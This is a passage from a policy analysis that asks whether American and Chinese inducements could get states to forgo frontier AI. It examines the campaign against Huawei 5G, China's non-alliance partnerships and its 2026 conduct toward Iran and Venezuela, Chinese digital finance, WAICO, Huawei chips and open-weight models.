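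Governments also disagreed about whether they could contain the risk. American officials argued that only a full ban would protect a network (R Street 2020), while several European governments thought it was enough to keep Huawei out of the core.

*Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (Taylor, 2019) describes how Washington first threatened to limit trade and intelligence sharing even with close allies that used Huawei. Like the State Department's 2026 draft letter on choosing sides, these warnings threatened a loss instead of offering a benefit. In August 2020 the State Department launched the expanded Clean Network, a programme for governments and companies that kept Chinese suppliers out of their systems.

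Export controls put pressure on Huawei itself. In May 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American sales to the company. A year later it extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology, and in August 2020 it tightened them again. After that, even governments that ignored the warnings had to consider whether Huawei could keep supplying and repairing its equipment.

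Washington also offered loans for equipment from Huawei's rivals, but China had started much earlier. Chinese banks had provided tens of billions of dollars in financing to Huawei's foreign customers, according to WITA's *A Concise Guide to Huawei’s Cybersecurity Risks and the Global Responses*, and state support helped the company undercut market prices.

### Britain, Germany, the Emirates and Brazil

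| Country | Main American pressure or offer | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Warnings, direct requests from Trump, chip controls | Limited role for Huawei in January 2020, ban in July 2020 | Up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years, by the government's estimate |
| Germany | Warnings about intelligence sharing | Partial removal agreed in July 2024 | No government estimate |
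| United Arab Emirates | Up to 50 F-35 fighter aircraft | Kept Huawei and suspended the aircraft talks in December 2021 | No F-35s |
| Brazil | Up to $1 billion in export finance for 5G and other sectors | No general ban | Stricter rules for a separate government network |

On 28 January 2020 the British government barred Huawei from the core of 5G networks and capped its share of the access network at 35%. On 14 July it reversed itself. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and had until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

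The new American chip controls came between the two decisions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that Britain could therefore no longer be confident of managing the risk. This gave the government a technical reason to change course, but it may also have wanted to do so for political reasons. Members of the governing party had rebelled against the January decision, and China had just imposed a security law on Hong Kong.

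Germany moved more slowly. The Conversation reported in July 2020 that the government was still adamant it would not ban Chinese suppliers. In 2024 it agreed with the three main operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, that they would remove some Chinese technology. The Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung zur Verhinderung eines Datenabflusses* (2026), the government's reply to a parliamentary question, sets out the terms. The operators must remove critical components made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. They must replace the critical functions of the two companies' management systems in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. The contracts are binding but leave Chinese base stations in place. The government said it had no information about the costs.

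The United States made the Emirates a much larger offer, an arms package worth about $23 billion that included F-35s. An American regulator had already raised concerns about Huawei on a 2019 visit to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, which were all using its equipment, according to ChannelE2E. After the Emirates signed an agreement to buy the F-35s in January 2021, American officials pressed them to remove Huawei from their networks, partly for fear that Chinese equipment could gather information about the aircraft.

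When the Emirates suspended the talks, they cited technical requirements, restrictions on how they could use the aircraft, and cost. Huawei was therefore only one of several obstacles. The Emirates could also buy fighters elsewhere, and they ordered 80 Rafales from France the same month. They later accepted limits on Chinese AI in return for American chips, which are harder to replace than fighters.

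The loan the United States offered Brazil was worth far less than its headline value of $1 billion, because Brazil would have had to repay it. Borrowing the full amount for ten years at two percentage points below the market rate would have saved Brazil at most $200 million in interest. Huawei had built most of Brazil's 4G network, so a ban could have forced operators to replace equipment they were still using. Brazil endorsed the principles of the Clean Network in November 2020, but a year later it auctioned its 5G frequencies without excluding operators that used Huawei equipment.

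### Germany and the EU in 2026

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making it compulsory for mobile operators across the EU to remove high-risk suppliers from their networks (European Parliament, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, 2026). Operators would have at most 36 months to do so after the EU published its list, according to Inside Privacy. By September, member governments wanted a more flexible deadline that took account of the security risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

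Operators object to the cost of removal. Huang's *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (2026) reports that GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of their trade association, put it at up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure. The operators would have to pay, so they have an interest in a high estimate. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) reports that the chief executives of 17 operators warned that removal could use up the money for building 5G and 6G networks. The Austrian operator Drei told Xinhua that a large-scale replacement would cost it several hundred million euros (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026). Science and Technology Daily and Xinhua are Chinese state outlets with a reason to publicise such complaints.

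The Commission wanted the power to designate whole countries as cyber security risks, but member governments dropped that provision from the proposal around the end of November because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). The revised draft would still let regulators ban equipment from individual companies such as Huawei.

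Germany and Spain are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers. Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026). Germany's network regulator, however, is considering whether to class 5G base stations as especially sensitive, which could lead to a ban on Chinese ones (Semlali, *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, 2026). Deutsche Telekom has urged the German government to resist the EU's Cyber Security Act (Seyfferth, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*, 2026). German operators may have to replace much more Chinese equipment than they agreed to remove two years earlier.

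### Which states restricted Huawei

*The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie et al., 2023) is the broadest comparison. It uses mainly news reports to classify the positions that 70 states with large or medium-sized economies held on 15 October 2021. Six had banned Huawei from 5G, and 23 had imposed considerable restrictions or had major operators that avoided the company. Another 23 were open to using Huawei, and 18 already used it without apparent restrictions.

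The table sorts those states by whether they had an American defence treaty at the time. It counts New Zealand and Thailand as allies, though the status of both is debatable. It leaves out the Rio Treaty, which is largely dormant.

| Position in October 2021 | US treaty allies | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | 1 |
| Considerable restrictions | 16 | 7 |
| Open to Huawei | 2 | 21 |
| Unrestricted use | 3 | 15 |

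Among the allies, 21 of 26 had restricted or banned Huawei, compared with 8 of the 44 other states. The five allies that had not were South Korea, Turkey, Hungary, the Philippines and Thailand. Counting the Rio states as allies would weaken the pattern, because nearly all of those in the sample were open to Huawei or already using it.

Some classifications are debatable. The World Trade Institute lists New Zealand among the countries that banned Huawei, while Christie and colleagues put it in the second group. Policies have also changed since 2021. Canada, for example, moved to a full ban in May 2022.

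Christie and colleagues also estimated how much American protection mattered to states' decisions on Huawei. In their model, the chance of using Huawei without restrictions fell from 44% for the state with the fewest American troops to 5% for the state with the most, while the chance of banning it rose from 2% to 25%. States that bought more of their weapons from the United States were also more likely to restrict Huawei.

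Alliance with the United States had a weaker effect in the model. It cut the chance of unrestricted use from 41% to 20%, but raised the chance of a ban only from 2% to 6%. This is probably because Christie and colleagues count "major non-NATO allies" such as Kuwait and Morocco as allies, although these states have no American defence treaty and were using Huawei freely.

### Rival explanations

Some of the apparent effect of American protection may be due to wealth. Christie and colleagues found that states with larger economies and military budgets were more likely to restrict Huawei, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. They tested these factors in a separate model from troops and alliances, so their results don't show how much protection matters among states with similar economies and military budgets. Qatar and South Korea had not restricted Huawei, even though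 both host large American forces.

Fear of China explains some decisions better. Australia banned Huawei in August 2018, before the American chip controls. India and Vietnam, which have territorial disputes with China, restricted the company without an American treaty. But the Philippines, which has both a dispute and a treaty, used Huawei freely. Across all 70 states, distance from Beijing made no clear difference to whether a state restricted Huawei. But distance is a crude measure of fear, and Christie and colleagues could not measure whether governments thought China had aggressive intentions.

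The amount of Huawei equipment a country already has seems to affect how quickly it removes that equipment more than whether it restricts Huawei. Huawei had more than 70% of the market in parts of Belgium, according to The Conversation, but Belgium still moved to bar high-risk suppliers from its 5G core in 2020. Price probably mattered more in poorer countries, where operators needed loans to build a network at all. Christie and colleagues had no measure of equipment prices, but they found that states that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more accepting of Huawei, while trade with the United States had no effect.

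The chip controls cannot explain why countries made different choices, because they raised the same doubts about Huawei's supplies everywhere. Seventeen months after the May 2020 rule, 41 of the 70 states were still using Huawei or open to it. The company survived on stockpiles and Chinese-made chips and remained the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. The controls may have been decisive in countries such as Britain, where the government was already under pressure to change its mind.

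### How far the case applies to frontier AI

Treaty allies complied the most, though often slowly. Britain allowed more than seven years for the removal of Huawei equipment, and Germany did not agree on a partial removal until 2024. Of the seven treaty allies that matter most to a limit on frontier AI, all but South Korea had restricted Huawei by October 2021. India and Malaysia had also restricted it, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were using its equipment without restriction. The data do not cover Taiwan.

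The evidence about loans is thinner. Christie and colleagues did not record what Washington offered each state, so their study cannot show how often loans or warnings worked on their own. Finance may have helped in Ecuador, which Christie and colleagues class as restrictive. In January 2021 the American development bank agreed to help Ecuador refinance its debts to China in a deal linked to the Clean Network. Most of the other non-allies that restricted Huawei had reasons of their own. India had a border dispute with China, for example, and Sweden and Finland are home to Huawei's competitors Ericsson and Nokia. The Emirates turned down something much more valuable than a loan.

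Existing dependence on American protection therefore seems to explain states' decisions about Huawei better than new inducements do. Washington openly warned states that already relied on American troops, weapons or intelligence that they might lose that support. Few of the non-allied states whose restraint would matter for AI depend on the United States to that extent, although the Gulf monarchies come close.

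European governments softened their cyber security law because they feared Chinese retaliation. A joint American and Chinese request to limit AI would be easier to accept in this respect, because China would have no reason to punish a state for joining a limit it had proposed or signed. European operators' resistance strengthens the case for making an offer before a country has built large computing clusters.

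Germany's experience also suggests that a limit should start with an inventory. The three mobile operators reported their critical Chinese components to the government on time. But in June 2026 the government still did not fully know where Chinese components were across the country's critical infrastructure, according to *Bundesregierung fehlt Lagebild zu chinesischen Bauteilen* (2026). Like mobile networks, large AI clusters have few owners, so governments should find them easier to register than parts scattered across power stations, railways and hospitals.

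Washington could also have reduced the opposition by helping to pay for replacements. Congress provided about $5 billion for small American carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the United States set up no comparable fund for operators in allied countries. In an AI agreement, the companies that had to close or convert their clusters would bear much of the cost, and a defence guarantee to their government would not compensate them. Direct payments might give them less reason to lobby against the limit.

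## China's partnerships without alliances

Most states that restricted Huawei relied on American protection. China has only one treaty ally and offers more than a hundred other states partnerships instead of alliances.

### Why China rejects alliances

The doctrine dates from 1982, when the Communist Party's 12th congress adopted an independent foreign policy. The party leader, Hu Yaobang, told delegates that China "will never be dependent on any big country", as quoted in Wikipedia's *12th National Congress of the Chinese Communist Party*. Chinese leaders had talked less about alliances since their quarrel with Moscow began in the late 1950s, according to the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme. But in 1982 they were still cooperating with the United States against the Soviet Union, so the doctrine allowed China to work closely with a great power.

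According to Decoding China, the Chinese government's official texts now describe alliances as part of an old way of thinking based on confrontation and blocs, and partnerships as based on mutual benefit. The Global Security Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2022, extends this argument. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, rejects "bloc confrontation", interference in other countries' internal affairs, and the pursuit of security at other countries' expense. By that reasoning, a defence treaty can threaten its members' neighbours even if the members consider it purely defensive.

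The paper lists twenty areas for cooperation, including an international mechanism for AI security, but contains no promise of military help. According to an assessment in the China Leadership Monitor, the initiative is broad and vague, most likely by design.

China may avoid alliances out of principle, out of weakness, or as a policy it could later reverse, but the origins of the practice suggest calculation. CIA analysts judged China's turn to a more independent policy in 1981 "largely tactical". They thought Chinese leaders were angry about American policy on Taiwan and wanted to show Washington that it could not take their support for granted. Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, told Japan's prime minister in 1982 that that year's Communist Party congress had mostly restated existing foreign policy, according to a record in the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

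Weakness partly explains why China avoids alliances today. Zhao (2026), who works at a Chinese research institute, writes in *Beyond winning and losing* that China lacks the alliances, military infrastructure and regional commands that the United States has built over decades. But he also says that Beijing does not want partnerships that automatically draw it into other countries' confrontations, and a stronger navy would not change that. Chinese leaders have kept the policy for more than forty years while their country grew far more powerful, so an AI agreement probably would not be enough reason to abandon it.

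### The ranks of partnership

China gives its partners graded titles. The table runs roughly from the closest to the least close.

| Title | Examples |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive strategic partnership of coordination | Russia |
| All-weather strategic cooperative partnership | Pakistan |
| All-weather strategic partnership | Venezuela |
| Comprehensive strategic partnership | Iran, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Malaysia |
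| Strategic partnership | Ukraine, as of 2013 |

Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Malaysia are among the twelve states that matter most to a limit on frontier AI. China gives all three the same partnership title it gives Iran, so their governments can learn something from how China treated Iran in 2026.

A high partnership rank does not guarantee much investment. In 2021 China and Iran signed a 25-year agreement worth $400 billion, according to Chatham House's *China’s economic statecraft has been exposed by US attacks on Iran* (2026). Four years later, Chatham House's *The Israel–Iran ceasefire is a relief for China* (2025) still described Chinese investment in Iran as relatively insignificant.

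China's partnerships look closer in trade. In 2025 China bought more than 80% of Iran's oil exports and three-quarters of Venezuela's. But American sanctions had left both countries with few other buyers, so the partnership title may have had little to do with these purchases.

It is hard to tell whether a higher partnership rank generally leads to more trade, arms sales or shared votes at the United Nations, because Beijing may give its highest titles to governments that already buy its weapons or vote with it. A fairer test would compare the same country before and after a promotion, and account for sanctions and changes of government.

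### Russia and Pakistan

China's closest relationship with another great power is based on a treaty of friendship with Russia. The two countries signed it in 2001, and their presidents extended it in June 2021 (Xinhua's *Russia committed to deepening ties with China*, 2021). It requires them to consult if either feels threatened, but it doesn't require either to fight for the other. China has not joined Russia's war in Ukraine.

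The war with Iran has made Russian oil and gas more valuable to China, but Zhao notes that Beijing still haggles over prices and investment terms, and does not want to replace dependence on the Gulf with dependence on Russia. He calls it a mistake to see energy cooperation between China and Russia as an alliance coming into effect.

Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, but no treaty obliges China to defend it. The commentator Jasim Al-Azzawi nonetheless places Pakistan in China's first tier of partners and describes China's commitments to it as ironclad (IANS, *China's stance during West Asia conflict showcases Iran as its second-tier partner*, 2026). Pakistan has sought formal defence commitments from other states, signing a pact with Saudi Arabia in September 2025 and another with Saudi Arabia and Turkey on 7 August 2026.

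Saudi Arabia has ties to both powers and still wanted these pacts. Zhao thinks governments in the region want several security partners instead of a single protector. If so, it would be harder for either Washington or Beijing to persuade Saudi Arabia to forgo frontier AI by offering protection alone.

### The treaty with North Korea

China's one defence treaty is worded more strongly than NATO's. Under Article II, if one side comes under armed attack and is at war, the other must "immediately render military and other assistance by all means at its disposal" ("The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance*, 1961). The wording is similar to the Soviet promise of 1950 that Shen and Xia interpret as including nuclear weapons, but China had no nuclear weapons in 1961.

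The treaty has no expiry date. Under Article VII, it stays in force until both sides agree to change or end it. A Chinese spokesman gave the same answer when a reporter asked about automatic renewal (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on July 7, 2021*, 2021). The Lowy Institute (2021) reports that the two countries renewed the treaty in 1981 and 2001, and that their leaders pledged in 2021 to renew it for another 20 years. These renewals were political gestures, since the legal commitment would have continued without them.

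The treaty does not require North Korea to remain non-nuclear, and it did not stop the country from building a nuclear bomb, first tested in 2006. Article IV requires the two sides to consult on important international questions, and some Chinese scholars argued that North Korea broke the treaty by declaring itself a nuclear power without consulting China. Chinese commentators also debated whether the treaty was out of date, according to 38 North's *How “Eternal” Is the Sino-DPRK Alliance?* (2021). In 2017 China enforced United Nations sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile tests, but North Korea kept its weapons.

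In Gerzhoy's account, nuclear restraint requires protection to depend on compliance, a condition China could hardly impose. RUSI's *China’s Only Ally* (2021) argues that Beijing has no choice but to support North Korea, even when relations are tense. If North Korean leaders share this view, they have little reason to fear that defying China would end its protection.

North Korea signed a similar defence treaty with Russia in June 2024, which soured its relations with China, according to the BBC's *What is the China-North Korea Treaty?* (2026). Article III of the 1961 treaty with China forbids alliances directed against the other party, but a pact aimed at the United States and its allies does not clearly break that rule. Russia's support also leaves North Korea with less to lose if China objects.

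Beijing chose to repair its relationship with North Korea. In June 2026 Xi made his first visit there in seven years (The Jerusalem Post, *Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un agree to expand China-North Korea cooperation*). The following month he and Kim Jong Un exchanged messages on the treaty's 65th anniversary. China's official summary, *Xi Jinping Exchanges Messages of Congratulations with General Secretary of the WPK* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), does not mention North Korea's nuclear weapons. This record gives other governments little reason to expect China to punish a breach of an AI limit.

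### The nuclear assurance to Ukraine

China has also made security promises that fall well short of an alliance. In December 1994, the same month Ukraine received the Budapest Memorandum, China gave Ukraine a separate security assurance, which China's ambassador sent to the United Nations (Li, 1994, in *Letter dated 12 December 1994 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

On 5 December 2013 Xi went further in a joint statement with Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych. China promised never to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and to provide a "nuclear security guarantee" if another state attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons or threatened to do so. The Washington Times (2013) reported that China had extended its nuclear umbrella to Ukraine.

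China's promise to Ukraine was misread as a nuclear umbrella. Arms Control Wonk's *A Chinese “Nuclear Umbrella” for Ukraine?* traces the promise to a statement China made to all non-nuclear states in 1995. In that statement, China said it would work for "necessary assistance" to the victim of a nuclear attack and "strict and effective sanctions" on the attacker (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). It also said the promise should not be read as support for using nuclear weapons. In its arms-control papers, China has long asked nuclear powers to give up their nuclear umbrellas and bring home the nuclear weapons they station abroad.

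Russia moved to seize Crimea less than three months after the joint statement. China has neither openly condemned the full invasion of 2022 nor actively upheld the security provisions of its 2013 treaty with Ukraine (Erickson 2022). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Broken Promise to Ukraine* argues that China broke its word, because the 1995 promise also covers the threat of nuclear aggression.

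Russia's conventional invasion alone did not trigger China's promise to Ukraine. Russia's nuclear warnings in 2022 may have, depending on whether they counted as a threat against Ukraine or were meant to keep NATO out of the war. China later joined Brazil and ten other countries in a general appeal against threatening to use nuclear weapons, according to Ukrinform's *China, Brazil warn against nuclear threats to Ukraine*.

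China's 1995 promise to Ukraine would have been weak even if China had kept it, because it committed China to seek help through the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. China could have met its obligation by proposing sanctions, even if Russia blocked them and Ukraine received nothing. A state considering a Chinese promise of help against AI-enabled attacks should check whether China could carry it out alone.

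### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Beijing condemned the use of force immediately and again at the United Nations two days later, according to ChinaFile's *How Will China Respond to Maduro’s Capture?* (2026). China took no concrete action against the United States. In September it was still asking for its interests in Venezuela to be protected (CGTN's *China says its lawful rights, interests in Venezuela must be protected*, 2026). It had lent Venezuela large sums and taken repayment in oil.

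The war with Iran tested China for longer than a one-night raid, which gives a distant partner no time to intervene. The war began on 28 February and by August had continued beyond a ceasefire. The best account of China's role, the Israeli study *Action Through Inaction?* (Lavi 2026), describes a deliberate Chinese effort to stay on good terms with Iran, the Gulf states and the United States.

| Possible help | What China did for Iran |
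|---|---|
| Troops or ships | Sent none |
| Weapons | Denied a reported sale of 300 to 400 shoulder-fired missile launchers |
| Materials and intelligence | Accepted no official responsibility for reported supplies from Chinese companies |
| Diplomacy | Sent an envoy, and its foreign minister made 26 phone calls |
| Guarantee of a settlement | Took on no official role |

Three people told Reuters about the missile contract, which they said was worth $60–70 million and went through a company in Hong Kong (The News International's *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks*, 2026). If they are right, China helped Iran more than it admits. Lavi also cites reports that Chinese companies shipped a chemical used to make missile fuel. But secret supplies are a poor substitute for a promise of defence, because the receiver can't rely on them in advance and the supplier can stop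 them without publicly breaking its word.

China had behaved similarly before. It criticised the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 but gave Iran no material support, and it had earlier backed United Nations sanctions on the country, according to Chatham House's *China is playing the long game over Iran* (2026). China broke no treaty in 2026, and Iran had little legal basis for expecting more help.

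China probably gave heavy weight to its relations with Washington. Chatham House concluded in March that China valued better relations with the White House far more than its ties with Iran or Venezuela. Trump visited Beijing in May, during the conflict, and in June he thanked Xi for staying "neutral" (Holland and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump thanks China's Xi, Russia's Putin for being 'neutral' in Iran war*).

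The Gulf states have a different complaint. Iran attacked the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are also China's partners. China bought most of Iran's oil, which gave it influence over Iran, yet Lavi finds little evidence that China used that influence to restrain Iran, even when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened China's own supplies. By Zhao's figures, China's crude imports fell to 7.12 million barrels a day in June 2026, 39% below the 2025 average. If losing that much oil did not lead China to press Iran hard, a Gulf government can't expect China to do so on the Gulf's behalf.

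China's policy had not changed by the autumn. In September its foreign minister affirmed support for Iran while urging both sides to stay rational (The Star's *China affirms support for Iran, but warns against Yemen spillover*, 2026). Zhao says Beijing would reconsider its position if Washington widened its attacks to try to bring about Iran's collapse, but he does not say what it would do instead.

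### What a promise not to interfere is worth

China's restraint also has defenders. In *China's Iran strategy an exercise in power without projection*, Jiang (2026) suggests that Beijing quietly changed the rules for how great powers behave. Lavi finds that Iran still regards China as its main strategic partner and that the Gulf states still see it as an important economic and political partner. These governments may never have expected China to fight for them.

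A promise not to interfere is also easier to believe than a promise to fight, because China can keep it by doing nothing, while an American president who honours a defence treaty may have to send soldiers to die. A state that accepts China's promise doesn't risk being drawn into a protector's war, as the Gulf states that host American forces were. A government that has good relations with its neighbours and mainly fears American pressure could reasonably value that promise more than a defence guarantee it doubts.

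Some people in allied countries also fear the United States. In a YouGov poll reported by The Diplomat in 2025, 46% of Danes saw the United States as a threat, compared with 44% for North Korea and 40% for Iran. The poll followed Trump's threats over Greenland and doesn't show that Danes would trust China.

But a Chinese promise not to interfere protects a government only from China, and it did not keep American forces out of Caracas. Its main value to a government that fears Washington is that the government can trade with China, borrow from it and use its AI models without changing domestic policies. That freedom has limits, as European fears of Chinese retaliation over the cyber security law showed.

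The promise of non-interference is also too small to secure much restraint by itself. In the earlier invented example, the state valued its own AI programme at 2. If it valued Chinese non-interference at 1, it would not give up the programme even if it were certain that China would keep its word. China would have to add loans, technology or a voice in bodies such as WAICO. Non-interference is not clearly conditional on restraint either, because China says it owes this to every state, whether or not that state trains frontier models.

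Asking other states to forgo frontier AI would strain the doctrine. China would be telling governments which technologies they may develop and asking them to admit inspectors, although the Concept Paper defends each country's right to choose its own path of development and criticises unilateral sanctions. But the paper also supports the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China has enforced United Nations sanctions against its own ally. China would probably find it easier to press for an AI limit through the Security Council, where it has a veto, than alone.

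## Chinese-financed networks, data centres and open models

China has more practice providing digital infrastructure than any other benefit it could add to non-interference. The Digital Silk Road, part of China's overseas infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, covers cables, mobile networks, data centres and cloud services. A Chinese policy paper proposed an "Information Silk Road" in 2015, and Xi Jinping called for a digital one in 2017. In 2026 China added AI training, an international organisation and increasingly capable open-weight models.

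### Who lends and who builds

In the classic arrangement, a government borrows from the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, and hires Huawei or another Chinese company to do the work. The bank usually pays the contractor directly, so the borrower receives a working network and owes the bank for it. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans (Capelouto 2026, *Token diplomacy*).

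The evidence on China's digital projects abroad supports only a rough total of tens of billions of dollars. The consultancy RWR Advisory put them at about $79 billion around 2019, but such counts mix finished work with announcements, and many loan contracts are secret. Larger figures cover every sector, including railways and power stations. AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary, found $1.34 trillion of Chinese grants and loans to 165 countries between 2000 and 2021. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, reports more than $1 trillion for over 4,000 Belt and Road projects since 2013.

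State lending has since shrunk. Chinese loans to African governments fell from more than $28 billion in 2016 to about $1 billion in 2022, then recovered to $4.6 billion in 2023, according to Boston University's database. Chinese companies increasingly invest their own money and sell services instead, such as computing power rented from their cloud regions abroad. Customers can already buy these services, so Beijing would have to subsidise them to offer an inducement.

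### The data centre at Diamniadio

Senegal opened a national data centre in June 2021 at Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. A Chinese loan covered the cost of 46 billion CFA francs (about €70 million), and Huawei supplied equipment and technical help. President Macky Sall ordered the government to move its data there from foreign servers, citing digital sovereignty. A state company, Sénégal Numérique, runs the centre.

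China's state banks often lend for such projects at about 2% over 20 years, with no repayment of principal for the first five. On those terms, Senegal would pay €1.4 million a year in interest at first, and about €6 million in the first year of repayment. These are small sums for a national budget. Losing Huawei's spare parts and engineers could hurt Senegal more, because its ministries depend on the machines every day.

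A centre of this kind does little to weaken a commitment to forgo frontier AI, because servers that store tax records and run government websites are of little use for training large models. But the centre remains useful only if somebody maintains it. Papua New Guinea borrowed about $53 million from the same Chinese bank for a data centre that Huawei built. A 2020 Australian-funded report found outdated encryption and expired firewall software, and Papua New Guinea's government had not set aside enough money for upkeep. Australia competes with China for influence in the Pacific, so it had an interest in the finding. Still, an offer that included ten years of maintenance would be worth considerably more than a new building alone.

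### Debt and leverage

Critics accuse China of setting "debt traps" by making loans it expects to go bad so that it can seize assets or extract concessions. Their usual example is Hambantota, a Sri Lankan port that a Chinese company leased for 99 years in 2017. In *The Chinese "Debt Trap" Is a Myth* (2021), Brautigam and Rithmire reply that Sri Lanka owed far more to other creditors and used the $1.1 billion from the lease to build up its foreign reserves. The port loans remained in force. Acker, Brautigam and Huang found no asset seizures in their study of Chinese lending in Africa, *Debt Relief with Chinese Characteristics* (2020).

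Borrowers can also renegotiate. Malaysia, one of the twelve states that matter most to a limit on frontier AI, suspended a Chinese-financed railway in 2018 and negotiated the price down from 65.5 billion ringgit to 44 billion the next year.

The evidence for less overt leverage is stronger. Gelpern and colleagues read 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries for *How China Lends* (2021). Many required secrecy, and some made the borrower keep money in accounts the lender could draw on. Default and cancellation clauses could let the lender demand early repayment after a policy change it disliked. A finance minister who has signed such a contract may avoid offending Beijing even without a threat. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese AI partnerships likewise begin with promises and end in dependence on Chinese infrastructure. Washington competes in this market, and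 its own customers experienced the problem of dependence in June 2026.

China could turn the same debt into an inducement. It might cancel a year's repayment each time inspectors reported that the borrower had trained no frontier models. A borrower that cheated would owe the next instalment, but China could not easily reclaim those it had already cancelled. Unlike chips, debt relief would not directly help anyone train a model. But it would reach few of the twelve states whose restraint matters, since probably only Malaysia among them has large Chinese development loans.

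### WAICO and the training places

Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Foreign Ministry, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). The total was 38 by mid-August (The Next Web, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). China's legislature approved ratification in November. The spokesman who announced it said China was "taking the lead", so the organisation was not yet fully operating (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026).

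The agreement creates a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and any state may join the organisation, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The organisation is meant to train officials, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonising technical standards among its functions. SESEC names 37 members, including Kenya, Senegal and Tanzania, which have all used Chinese digital finance. Malaysia is the only one of the twelve states on the list.

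The day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised to set up application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system (Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026)). If WAICO's other 37 members received all the training places, each would get about 27 a year. China has begun to deliver the training, with a workshop at Peking University in September that drew representatives from 37 countries (Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026)). The workshop lasted six days, which is long enough to help a ministry buy AI sensibly but not to teach anyone to train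 a frontier model.

Outside experts disagree about how much WAICO will add. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks it will mostly group together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. Alex He, a specialist on Chinese governance, expects China to pay for much of the work, as it did when it founded development banks (He, in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*). Both could be right, since putting existing projects under a new name can also attract new money.

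The Council may be the most useful part for an agreement on frontier AI. China could offer members a real say over a limit, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not give them, and China would give up little by doing so. It would have to extend the offer to states outside WAICO, because most of the states with chips and laboratories have not joined.

### Chinese chips for export

A country that runs its AI on Chinese chips does not need an American licence to buy more. But China has few chips to spare, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and cannot meet demand from Chinese laboratories. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, then withdrew the announcement. The same month, the American government warned that using Ascend chips could break its export rules, so buyers also take on a legal risk.

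Performance is a further limit. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese engineers described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and that one called them "less than H100". Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, which helps with training but does less to provide the cheap answers that a school system or tax office needs. China's own laboratories still train their best models largely on Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad.

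Even weak chips could quickly exhaust a strict limit. If 3,000 Ascend chips each ran at half the speed of an H100, they would reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. China would therefore have to supply chips under the same inspection as American ones, or rent out computing power from sites its companies run.

### How far open models have spread

A state can adopt an open-weight model without a loan or a shipment. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In August it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two versions of Claude (Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026)).

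Chinese open models are widely adopted, but the extent is hard to measure. Chatham House cites nearly one billion total downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models, while others report three billion in six months, so the figures must come from different dates or methods. The Next Web reports that developers have also made more than 300,000 modified versions of Qwen, which are better evidence of use than downloads.

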